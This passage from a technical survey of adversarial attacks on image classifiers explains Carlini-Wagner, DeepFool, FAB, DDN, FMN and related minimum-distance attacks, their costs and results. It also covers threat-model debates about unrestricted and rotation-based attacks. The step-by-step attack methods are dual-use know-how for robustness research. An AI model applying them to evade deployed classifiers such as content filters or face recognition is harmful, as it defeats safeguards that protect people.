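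The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack works by elimination:

1. Run the ℓ2 attack with every pixel free to change.
2. For each pixel, multiply the change by the gradient of g there. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to the error.
3. Restore the pixel that contributed least to its original value, and fix it there.
4. Repeat with the remaining pixels until the ℓ2 attack fails.

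The attack returns the last set of pixels that worked. No smaller set along that path did, but a different set might work with fewer pixels. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once even if all three of its channels change, whereas ℓ0 as defined earlier would count it three times.

The ℓ∞ norm causes a different problem. Its gradient acts only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the penalty pushes down the first and leaves the second free to grow, and then they swap places. Carlini and Wagner found that gradient descent got stuck oscillating in this way. They therefore replace the norm with a sum of the amounts by which the changes exceed a threshold τ:

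minimise c · g(x + δ) + Σ max(δᵢ − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, they multiply τ by 0.9 and run it again. They stop when the attack can't meet the threshold. Their average change on MNIST for a random target class is 0.16, which takes about 17 reductions to reach. For both versions, they start with a very small c and double it until the attack works.

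Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 and ℓ2 attacks were a large improvement on undefended models. When they took the easiest wrong class for each CIFAR-10 image, their average ℓ2 distance was 0.17, against 0.85 for DeepFool. The gap was smaller for ℓ∞. By the same measure, their ℓ∞ attack averaged 0.0092 on CIFAR-10, while an older fixed-budget method, repeated over many values of ε, averaged 0.0078, even though they state that their attacks find closer examples on every data set.

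### Defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner built these attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence that looked very strong in 2016. Its developers had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Defensive distillation trains a first network with its scores divided by a constant T, the temperature, before they become probabilities. It then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce those probabilities, also at temperature T, and runs the second network at temperature 1.

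The second network learns scores about T times larger than usual. At temperature 1, these scores give the top class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. The older attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow. Researchers now call this gradient masking, which means making the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

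Carlini and Wagner's attacks use the scores directly, so their gradients survive. At T = 100 they succeeded on every image, in all three distances. These are the average distances for randomly chosen target classes:

| Distance and data set | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (pixels), MNIST | 16 | 19 |
| ℓ0 (pixels), CIFAR-10 | 13 | 15 |
| ℓ2, MNIST | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| ℓ2, CIFAR-10 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
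| ℓ∞, MNIST | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| ℓ∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They conclude that distillation adds almost no value. That is fair for MNIST, where the mean ℓ2 distance also showed no relation to the temperature. On CIFAR-10, however, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances rose by about 80%. Both distances remained small, with the ℓ∞ distance at about 6/255. A stronger attack might also have found closer examples.

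The 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the change was. When an attack has no limit, the evidence about robustness comes from the distance. Rony and colleagues (2018) ran the same ℓ2 attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 model and on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained one. It succeeded on every image for both, but the average distance was 0.13 for the ordinary model and 0.69 for the adversarially trained one.

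### Whether a penalty is a constraint

An attack with a distance penalty has no stated radius, but each weight implies one. Suppose δ is the best solution for some weight c, and its length is r. No perturbation of length r or less can have a lower error term g, because its total would then be lower too. So δ also solves the fixed-budget problem of minimising g within radius r.

For a convex problem, the correspondence between weights and radii holds in both directions. A problem is convex here if the distance and the error term both curve upwards or run straight, so that their total has no separate valleys. In the straight-boundary example from the first section, the score was 5 and an attack with weight c moved a distance of 2.5c, up to the boundary at 1. A weight of 0.2 therefore corresponds to a radius of 0.5, a weight of 0.3 corresponds to a radius of 0.75, and every other radius up to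 the boundary also has a corresponding weight.

Neural networks aren't convex, and some radii then have no weight. Suppose the margin at distance t is 5(1 − t³), so that it falls slowly at first and then quickly, reaching zero at t = 1. Up to the boundary, the total is

t² + 5c(1 − t³)

The penalised objective is always lowest at t = 0 or t = 1. The attack stays at t = 0 for c below 0.2 and jumps to t = 1 for c above 0.2. No value of c gives a radius of 0.5, although a fixed-budget attack at 0.5 has a valid solution there, with a margin of about 4.4.

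Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally that a weighted sum can miss solutions in this way, and that no choice of weight will recover them. They are writing about training models under strict requirements. They exempt penalties that apply only when a requirement is violated. Carlini and Wagner's error term is such a penalty when κ = 0, since it is zero once the target class scores at least as high as every other class.

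In the example, the exemption means that any c above 0.2 leads to the boundary, where the attacker wants to be. In general, if the true minimum of Carlini and Wagner's objective reaches the target class, it is the closest input that does, whether or not the objective is convex. A closer one would have the same zero penalty and a smaller distance, so its total would be lower.

The attack needs an error term that stops falling at the boundary. Suppose the error term in the example kept falling beyond t = 1, and the valid pixel range allowed moves up to t = 2. The total would then be lowest at 0 or 2, depending on c, and the attack would never return the true minimum of 1. The loss in the L-BFGS attack also keeps falling past the boundary, so Szegedy and colleagues claim an exact solution only for convex losses.

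Carlini and Wagner assume that some c always makes the penalised problem match the original one. This can also fail if the margin flattens as it approaches zero. With a margin of (1 − t)², the attack stops at t = c/(1 + c), which is short of the boundary for every finite c. As *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out, penalty methods don't guarantee a solution that meets the original condition, so the attacker must check that each result is an error.

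In practice, the larger problem is that gradient descent may not find the true minimum, whatever the weight. The argument above applies only to true minima, so the distances an attack finds are still only upper bounds on the minimal distance.

A penalty is therefore a kind of constraint, but the radius differs between inputs and the attacker learns it only after the attack. Ramirez and colleagues object that a penalty weight has no meaning on its own, whereas anyone can check a stated limit. This objection would be serious if researchers reported the weight, c, but they report the distance. The distance has the same units as a budget, so a reader with a limit in mind can discard every result above it.

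### What raising κ does to the distance

With κ above zero, the attack has to go past the boundary until the target class leads by κ. For a straight boundary the distance becomes

distance = (|score| + κ) / (dual norm of the weights)

In the example, where the score and the ℓ2 dual norm are both 5, κ = 5 doubles the distance from 1 to 2, and κ = 20 raises it to 5. The attack still minimises the distance, but it now finds the closest input that the model misclassifies with a confidence of at least κ.

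Attackers accept the extra distance because confident errors are more likely to fool other models. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST models on separate halves of the data and attacked one of them. The share of examples that also fooled the other rose steadily with the confidence parameter κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. Examples made on an ordinary network needed κ = 40 to fool a distilled one. This gave a second way to break the defence that didn't use its gradients. Szegedy and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they lengthened their perturbations. They made examples on one MNIST network and tested them on another trained on a different half of the data. Increasing the distortion from 0.062 to 0.1 raised the second network's error rate from 5.9% to 43%.

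The meaning of κ also depends on the model, because κ is measured in units of score. The distilled MNIST network's scores were roughly 80 times as large as the ordinary network's, so a lead of 20 was a small step for the distilled network but a very confident error for the ordinary one. Distances measured with κ above zero therefore don't belong on the same robustness curve as distances to the nearest error.

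## Attacks that follow the decision boundary or shrink the allowed radius

Several later attacks avoid Carlini and Wagner's search over the weight c. Some take the formula for the distance to a straight boundary and apply it repeatedly to a curved one. Others run an attack that limits the size of the perturbation, and keep changing the limit. Most need tens to about a thousand gradient computations per image, whereas the search over c can need tens of thousands.

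### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treat the model as linear near the current image. If Zₖ is the score for class k and Zₒ the score for the class the model first chose, they estimate the distance to the boundary with class k as

distance to class k ≈ |Zₖ − Zₒ| / ‖∇Zₖ − ∇Zₒ‖₂

This is the formula for a straight boundary, with a difference of gradients in place of the weights. The attack then works as follows:

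1. Estimate the distance to every other class.
2. Choose the class with the smallest estimate.
3. Move the image straight to that class's linearised boundary.
4. If the model's answer has not changed, compute new gradients at the new point and repeat.
5. Lengthen the total perturbation by 2%, because the steps often end on the boundary without crossing it.

With two classes, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For other norms, the attack uses the dual norm in the denominator, and in ℓ∞ each step moves every coordinate by the same amount.

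On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image on a laptop, while the L-BFGS attack took more than 50. The average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length for DeepFool, 2.4% for L-BFGS, and 12% for the fast gradient sign method. The comparison is unfair to the fast gradient sign method because it changes every pixel by the same amount, which suits ℓ∞ but makes the perturbation longer than necessary in ℓ2. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single ε for the whole data set with this method, large enough to fool the model on 90% of the images.

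The DeepFool paper acknowledges that its algorithm is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, but says the results are believed to be good approximations. Later measurements on larger networks don't support that belief.

### Why DeepFool stops too far away

The smallest ℓ2 perturbation ends on the decision boundary and, where the boundary is smooth, meets it at a right angle. At any other angle, moving the perturbed image slightly along the boundary would bring it closer to the original. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) tested DeepFool's perturbations for both properties on CIFAR-10 networks.

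On a ResNet-18, a common image network, the share of images that fooled the model fell sharply only when DeepFool's perturbations were shortened to about 90% of their length, so DeepFool had often gone past the boundary. The cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its endpoint, which is 1 when the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle, averaged 0.89 for a small, old network but only 0.14 for the ResNet-18.

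An invented example with two coordinates shows how the wrong angle arises. Let u and v be the changes to the two coordinates, and let the margin be

2 − u(1 + v)

At the original image, only u affects the margin, so DeepFool changes only u. It stops when it reaches the boundary at (2, 0), a distance of 2 from the image. At that point, v affects the margin twice as strongly as u. The closest boundary point is near (1.14, 0.75), at a distance of 1.37 from the image.

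SuperDeepFool adds one correction. Once DeepFool has found an error, the attack takes the gradient at that endpoint and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along it. If the model now classifies the image correctly, DeepFool runs again from the new point. In the example:

- DeepFool reaches (2, 0), and the correction moves the point to (0.4, 0.8), where the margin is 1.28 and the answer is still correct.
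- DeepFool takes one more step, to about (1.08, 0.95), and finds an error.
- The correction moves the point to about (1.23, 0.68). The model still makes an error there, so the attack stops, at a distance of 1.40.

On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the correction reduced the median distance from 0.26 to 0.09 and increased the average number of gradient computations from 14 to 25. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues applied the correction three times after each DeepFool step instead of once, the perturbations were longer, perhaps because the corrections undid DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

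A perturbation that meets the boundary at a right angle isn't necessarily the smallest, though. With a margin of 4 − 2u − v², both attacks stop at (2, 0), where the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary and has length 2. The point (1, √2) is also on the boundary and is 1.73 away.

### Choosing which class to aim for

DeepFool's distance estimate also helps choose a target class, which fixed-budget attacks often need. AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, even on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, instead rank classes by DeepFool's estimate, the score gap divided by the length of the gradient difference.

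Suppose class A trails the correct class by 2 points with a gradient difference of length 1, and class B trails by 6 points with a gradient difference of length 10. Dividing each gap by the length gives estimated distances of 2 and 0.6, so class B is the better target despite its lower score. In two ImageNet examples, the attack succeeded on the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest scores, which AutoAttack would not have targeted.

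DeepFool recomputes the ratio at every step, whereas MALT computes it only once, at the original image, for each of the 100 highest-scoring classes. MALT then runs AutoAttack's version of PGD, targeting the best nine classes. This takes at most 1,900 passes through the network, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack. Melamed and colleagues report that MALT succeeded on every image where AutoAttack did, and on several more.

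A ranking made at the original image is useful only if the gradients change little on the way to the boundary. Melamed and colleagues prove a result of this kind for two-layer networks whose training data lie in a flat, low-dimensional subspace. Large ImageNet models are far from those conditions, so the evidence for MALT is mainly experimental.

### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

After its first step, DeepFool does not pull the search back towards the original image. It also ignores the valid pixel range when it computes a step, and then clips the result. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses both weaknesses with FAB, the minimal-distortion attack in AutoAttack.

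Clipping can leave an image short of the decision boundary. Suppose two pixels have values 0.9 and 0.3 and weights 3 and 4, and the score is 2. The shortest move to the boundary is (−0.24, −0.32), which would take the second pixel to −0.02. Clipping returns that pixel to 0 and leaves a score of 0.08. FAB instead finds the closest valid point on the boundary. It lowers the second pixel by 0.3, as far as it can go, and the first by 0.267, which brings the score to zero. For a whole image, this calculation takes about as long as sorting the pixels.

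Each iteration has five steps:

1. Linearise the boundaries at the current image and choose the nearest, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the valid point on that flat boundary closest to the current image, and the valid point closest to the original image.
3. Take a weighted average of these two points.
4. Go slightly past it, to make an error more likely.
5. If the model makes an error there, save the image if it is the closest so far, and then move a tenth of the way back towards the original.

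The weighted average in step 3 keeps the search near the original. If the current image is at distance a from the flat boundary and the original is at distance b, the second point gets a weight of a/(a + b), up to a fixed maximum. For a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the weight is 0.1. The weight has to be small when the current image is close to the boundary, because the linear approximation is accurate only near the current image.

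After the last iteration, FAB searches along the line between the original and the best adversarial example. If the wrong class leads by 1 point at the adversarial example and the correct class leads by 4 at the original, FAB estimates by linear interpolation that the decision boundary is a fifth of the way back to the original. It tests that point and repeats the estimate on the shorter segment, three times in all.

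Multiplying all of the model's scores by a constant doesn't affect FAB, because the score gap and its gradient scale by the same factor. Large scores like those defensive distillation produced therefore don't interfere with the attack, as long as the computer can still represent the gradients.

Brendel and Bethge's attack also follows the boundary, but it starts on the other side, from an image that the model already assigns to another class. It uses a binary search between that image and the original to find a point near the boundary. It then moves along the boundary towards the original, solving a small optimisation problem at each step to find the best move within a limited radius.

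### Changing the radius during the attack

The Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN) attack projects onto a ball, as PGD does, but changes the ball's radius after every step. Rony and colleagues (2018) start with an ℓ2 radius of 1. At each iteration, they add a step along the loss gradient to the perturbation. They then reduce the radius by 5% if the model misclassified the image before that step, or increase it by 5% otherwise, and rescale the perturbation to exactly the new radius.

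The 5% is based on the precision of image files. The smallest change to an image is one brightness step in one coordinate, and 100 reductions of 5% take the radius from 1 to about 1.5 of those steps, which rounds to one. When the search alternates between the two sides of the boundary, each pair of changes multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the radius still shrinks slowly.

With 100 gradient computations, DDN averaged a distance of 1.46 on MNIST, while Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged 1.40 with about 54,000. On ImageNet, DDN averaged 0.38 and Carlini and Wagner's attack 0.47, although DDN failed on 0.4% of the images at that setting. DeepFool matched DDN's average on ImageNet but failed on about a quarter of the MNIST images.

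DDN is fast enough to use in adversarial training. When Rony and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on DDN examples, they limited the perturbations to a length of 1, which reintroduced a fixed budget.

### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack, step by step

DDN works only in ℓ2. The Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack extends the idea to ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞. It uses the margin, m, instead of the training loss and estimates its first radius from the model. Let ε be the current radius, γ the fraction by which it changes, and q the index of the dual norm. The attack starts with δ = 0 and repeats two steps.

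**Radius step.** Compute the margin m and its gradient at the current image.

- If the attack has not yet found an error, set ε = ‖δ‖p + m / ‖∇m‖q.
- If the model makes an error on the current image, save δ if it is the smallest so far. Set ε to (1 − γ)ε or to the size of the smallest saved perturbation, whichever is less.
- If the attack found an error earlier but the current answer is correct, set ε to (1 + γ)ε.

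The perturbation step moves δ in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. If the norm of δ now exceeds ε, the step projects δ back onto the ball, and then clips the pixels to their valid range.

Both γ and the length of the perturbation step shrink during the run, so the search settles near the boundary. The first rule again uses the straight-boundary formula to estimate the remaining distance, then adds it to the distance already covered, so the user doesn't have to supply a starting radius.

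In an invented example, suppose the search moves along a single line and the margin at distance t is 4 − 2t − t², so the true boundary is at t ≈ 1.236. The perturbation step has length 1 in the first iteration and 0.9 in the second. γ is 4% in the third iteration and 3.5% in the fourth.

| Iteration | Current distance | Margin | New radius ε | New distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 + 4/2 = 2 | 1 |
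| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1/4 = 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −0.06 | 1.25 × 0.96 = 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.16 | 1.20 × 1.035 = 1.242 | 1.242 |

In the first iteration, the estimated radius is too large, but the step is short and stays inside it. In the second, the step would reach 1.9, and the projection cuts it to 1.25, just past the boundary. The attack saves that perturbation and tries a smaller radius, which is too small. The fourth iteration enlarges the radius slightly and ends at 1.242, where the margin is −0.03, so the attack has found a closer misclassified point. With a real image, the perturbation also changes direction, moving around the ball towards points with a lower margin.

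DDN and FMN apply a norm constraint at every iteration, with a radius that the attack, rather than the user, sets for each image. The radius grows when the attack has not found an error, whereas a fixed-budget attack would stop and count the image as robust. An attack "without a norm constraint" has no limit on its final perturbation, but its individual steps may still be tightly limited.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* reports its clearest gain in ℓ1. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, the median ℓ1 distance was 3.04 for FMN, 3.75 for Brendel and Bethge's attack and 4.79 for FAB. In ℓ∞, the three medians were within 0.001 of one another. FMN did slightly worse than Brendel and Bethge's attack on two robust MNIST models in ℓ∞, possibly because those models have noisy or flat gradients near the original images.

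### Tuning

The figures above come from running each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and keeping the best result. The distances were larger when each attack used the same settings for every image. On an MNIST model trained for provable robustness, the median ℓ2 distance rose from 0.94 to 1.56 for FMN, from 0.79 to 1.15 for DDN and from 2.97 to 16.30 for FAB.

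*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris et al., 2024) automates the choice of settings for the ℓ∞ version of FMN. It combines three loss functions with several methods of updating the perturbation, and tries 32 sets of numerical settings for each of the 12 combinations. The first eight sets are nearly random, and a statistical model fitted to the earlier results proposes the rest to reduce the median distance. HO-FMN also drops FMN's first estimate of the radius, which would need an extra gradient for some losses, because it made little difference to the final distances.

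Tuning FMN improved the attack on all 12 robust models that Mura and colleagues tested. On one CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 63.5% with ordinary FMN to 59.6% with the tuned version. They also report that tuned FMN gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack's version of PGD on seven of the nine CIFAR-10 models.

That count uses whichever of three tuned versions did best on the test images. The version that ranked first during tuning won on four models, lost on four and tied on one. Only that version was tested on the three ImageNet models, and it won on all three, by between 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points.

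For a batch of 128 images, the tuned attack took about 5 seconds, while PGD with a five-step binary search over the budget took 18 to 20 seconds and found nearly the same median distance. But tuning one combination took about 263 seconds, so tuning all 12 would take nearly an hour for each model. The tuned attack would have to run on nearly 30,000 images, about three times the size of CIFAR-10's test set, to save as much time as the tuning took. Finding smaller perturbations is a better reason to tune than saving time.

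### Multipliers, sparse changes and decisions alone

The augmented Lagrangian attack, ALMA, keeps a penalty but adjusts its weight at every iteration. Rony and colleagues (2020) set the new weight to the slope of the penalty function at the current margin. The function is steep while the model classifies the input correctly and nearly flat after an error. A second parameter makes the penalty steeper if the attack has found no error and the margin has stopped improving. The attack divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so rescaling the scores has no effect.

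Primal-dual attacks also adjust the weight during the run. They alternate between updating the perturbation to lower the weighted sum of distance and margin, and updating the weight, which rises while the model classifies the input correctly and falls once it doesn't. For norms with corners, where the gradient is undefined, the attacks can use a proximal step, which reduces the norm directly. In ℓ1, this step moves each change towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With an amount of 0.1, changes of 0.3 and −0.05 become 0.2 and 0.

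The σ-zero attack handles ℓ0 by replacing the count of changed coordinates with the smooth sum Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), where σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.01 as 0.09, and no change as 0. The attack follows the gradient of this sum together with the loss, and after each step it sets changes smaller than a threshold to zero. The threshold rises when the model misclassifies the input and falls otherwise, much as FMN adjusts its radius.

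Some attackers see only the model's final decision, with no scores or gradients. They can still find the boundary by starting from an image that the model misclassifies and searching along the line to the original. HopSkipJumpAttack, for example, then adds small random changes at the boundary and checks which cause errors. Averaging the results gives an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary, which the attack uses to move closer to the original. Every random change requires a query, so these attacks need far more queries than attacks that compute the same direction from one gradient.

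### What the attacks cost

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared seven ℓ2 attacks by the average number of gradient computations per image. Each computation needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. They reported distances as medians.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary model: distance | Gradients | ImageNet, robust model: distance | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 | 14 | 1.36 | 34 |
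| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 | 25 | 0.80 | 49 |
| ALMA | 0.10 | 100 | 0.85 | 100 |
| DDN | 0.13 | 100 | 1.10 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 0.11 | 100 | 0.81 | 900 |
| FMN | 0.11 | 100 | 0.82 | 1,000 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 | 90,000 | 1.17 | 52,000 |

SuperDeepFool performs best in this comparison by its own developers, but the amounts of computation are not fully comparable. SuperDeepFool stops on its own, while ALMA, DDN, FAB and FMN run for a set number of iterations even if they stopped improving long before. In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, FMN needed only 28 queries to come within 10% of its final ℓ2 distance on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, and DDN needed 13.

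The counts for FAB are also inconsistent. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues list 10,000 gradients for 1,000 iterations on MNIST, which would fit one gradient per class at each iteration, but only 100 for CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. The basic version of FAB is slow because it needs a gradient for each class. On the same CIFAR-10 model, FAB took about 84 milliseconds per query and FMN about 25.

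With too few iterations, an attack can overestimate the distance needed to fool a robust model. On an MNIST network trained for provable robustness, ALMA found a median distance of 1.26 with 1,000 gradients, and SuperDeepFool found 1.37 with 52. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues cut ALMA to 100 iterations, its median distance rose fourfold, although it still fooled the model on nearly every image. The user therefore has to check that the distance has stopped falling, as well as whether the attack succeeds.

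## The case that an adversarial example need not be close to anything

All the attacks described so far measure a change from an original image. Some researchers consider the original and the distance convenient for research but not part of the definition of an adversarial example. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. He coined the term while co-writing Szegedy and colleagues' paper, where it meant a slightly altered image. He also notes that the field has no standard definition.

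His own example is a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which he took with his phone while looking for a setting that would confuse a vision model. The model's only tag for it was "material". His family weren't sure what it was, but they could tell it was fruit, and their best guess was an apple. The photograph wasn't made by perturbing an earlier image, so there is no distortion to measure.

Goodfellow's definition departs from common usage in two other ways. Under it, a model errs when its output differs from the correct answer, not from human perception, because people also make mistakes and fall for optical illusions. The definition also includes inputs that fail to fool the model, because otherwise every model's error rate on adversarial examples would be 100%.

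### What the distance is for

Goodfellow still sees a use for norm bounds. Scoring a model on a new image requires the correct label, and asking people for labels is slow and expensive. If the new image is close enough to a labelled test image, a researcher can assume that it has the same label and score the model automatically.

On this view, ε should be as large as it can be without changing the true class, so that the test covers as many inputs as possible. Goodfellow would prefer to test models on every possible input, if he could label them all. He calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep perturbations too small to notice.

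This also changes the reason for choosing a norm. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel leaves an MNIST digit's class unchanged. Goodfellow compares the size of this noise with the distances between digits of different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The noise has an ℓ2 length of 4.8, but the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, are only 2.83 apart. An ℓ2 budget large enough to allow the noise would also let an attacker turn one digit into another. In ℓ∞ the noise measures 0.3 and the closest pair are 0.76 apart, so a budget of 0.3 allows the noise without letting an attacker turn one digit into another.

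Goodfellow calls the norm-bounded attack a toy game. He values it for basic research because its rules are clear and defenders find it hard to win, but he doesn't think it describes a practical security problem.

### Five kinds of attacker

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) looked for a practical security problem that fits the toy game. Well over fifty recent papers on defences had assumed much the same attacker, who receives a random image from the data and may perturb it within a budget. Gilmer and colleagues instead divided attackers into five kinds by what they may submit.

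| What the attacker may submit | Example | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | None found | Someone could compare it with the original |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter | Viewers must still enjoy the match |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | Getting past a camera that looks for banned people | Guards are watching |
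| Any input with the required content | Email spam, malware | The advertisement must be readable, or the program must work |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face | Only what the attacker can physically make |

In the boxing example, the viewers want the attack to succeed, so they will tolerate cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Pirates already use changes of this kind. People who upload intimate pictures to harass someone must also preserve enough of the content to keep the victim recognisable, but they don't need to hide the alteration.

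The banned people can choose which of them tries to enter and what disguise to wear, as long as the guards see a normal, mostly uncovered face, so they aren't limited to altering a fixed image. Spammers often design their images from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. Malware authors can rewrite a program in any way that keeps it working, and they have no reason to limit the number of features that change. A phone thief has to fool only the phone's face recognition, not a person, and attackers have already done this with the iPhone X.

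Gilmer and colleagues found no real attack that needs an indistinguishable change. A subtle change can help, because the attacker can deny it more easily or use it for longer before anyone notices. But if it fails, the attacker can try a more visible one.

They reach the same conclusion about the examples that other papers use to justify small perturbations:

- **Stop signs.** Anyone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover it with a bag or knock it over. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway.
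- **Licence plates.** A driver who receives a ticket because of a misread plate can have a person review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the plate would defeat human reviewers as well.
- **Cheques.** If a cash machine misreads an altered cheque, a bank teller who looks at the image will see the real amount. An ordinary forgery might do better.
- **Face recognition at a checkpoint.** Patterned glasses may fool the software, but a good mask could fool both the software and the guard.

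Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches and admit that they don't know every relevant detail of the systems. Their survey is evidence that researchers had not justified the usual rules, but it is weaker evidence that no attacker will ever need an invisible change.

### Errors outside the ball

An attacker may not need to alter an input. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack," in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow adds that the attacker can then keep sending that input.

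Adversarial training can make this attack easier, because it often increases the error rate on unaltered images. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) reports that an ordinary CIFAR-10 model classified 92.62% of unaltered test images correctly, and an ℓ∞ adversarially trained one 80.21%. An attacker choosing test images at random would need about 14 attempts on average to find an error in the ordinary model, and about five in the adversarially trained one.

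Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors about how much this matters, and the paper includes his dissent. He thinks the number of errors is usually less important than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method picks a single point in the ball around an image. That point has no volume, but most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it.

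He proposes choosing a model based on how often it will face an attacker. In one comparison of ImageNet models, a robust model made fewer errors overall than an ordinary one only if at least 7.1% of the inputs were adversarial. That figure assumes a particular ℓ∞ attack, and a stronger one could lower either model's accuracy, so the true threshold is uncertain.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested attacks that preserve an image's content but ignore distance. They used Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had yet broken within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. One attack changed only background pixels more than two steps from any bright part of the digit. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It used no information about the network's weights or training data, and half the time it found an error within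 six attempts.

A larger ε couldn't have covered changes this large, because a norm ball big enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits. The result shows that a network can be very robust inside the ball and still fail on digits that any person can read. It doesn't refute Mądry and colleagues' claim, because they never said that their network would resist such changes.

### Rotated, shifted and generated images

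A small rotation or shift hardly changes what a person sees, but it can produce a large pixel distance. If a 32-by-32 image of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every black pixel becomes white and every white one black. The ℓ2 distance is then 55.4, the largest possible for an image of that size.

Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height, which is three pixels for CIFAR-10. They tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, and counted an image as correct only if the model classified all 775 versions correctly. They also tested each model on one random combination and on the worst of ten.

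| Data set and model | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 10 | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 94.23% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 98.65% | 88.02% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 60.93% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ adversarial training | 80.21% | 58.33% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.39% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

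Training against small pixel changes (ℓ∞ adversarial training) made the MNIST model much worse at handling rotations and shifts, and it helped the CIFAR-10 model only slightly against the full search. Cropping doesn't explain the errors, because the ordinary model's accuracy still fell to 6.55% when Engstrom and colleagues put the CIFAR-10 images on a larger black canvas so that nothing was cut off.

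Gradients were also much less useful than for pixel changes. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 model, a 200-step gradient search left accuracy at 62.69%, while trying ten random combinations of angle and shift reduced it to 20.13%. The gradient search gets stuck because the loss has many poor local maxima over angles and shifts.

A defence aimed at these changes worked better. Engstrom and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on the worst of ten random transformations of each image, which raised its accuracy under the full search to about 70%. Taking a vote among the model's predictions on several randomly transformed copies of each image raised it further, to about 82%.

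Newer models still have this problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a one-pixel shift could significantly change a state-of-the-art model's representation of about 40% of test images.

Rotation attacks replace the limit on pixel distance with a limit on the transformation, here 30° of rotation and three pixels of shift. One can also search for the smallest rotation or shift that causes an error, as Fawzi and Frossard did in 2015. The results are therefore a good argument against relying on pixel distances, but a weaker one against using any distance at all.

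Attacks with generated images do without a distance altogether. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) gives the formal definition. Let O be the set of images under consideration, f(x) the model's answer for image x, and o(x) the correct answer. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

all x in O such that f(x) ≠ o(x)

The definition contains no original image, no δ and no ε.

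It comes from Song, Kushman and Shu (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. They used a generative adversarial network, which trains two models against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator tries to tell those images from real ones. Their version also takes a class as input, so it can produce a handwritten 3 on request. The attack then has three steps:

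1. Choose a class, such as 3.
2. Keep the class fixed and search over the random numbers for an image that the generator considers likely but the target model classifies as something else.
3. Ask people whether the image really shows the chosen class.

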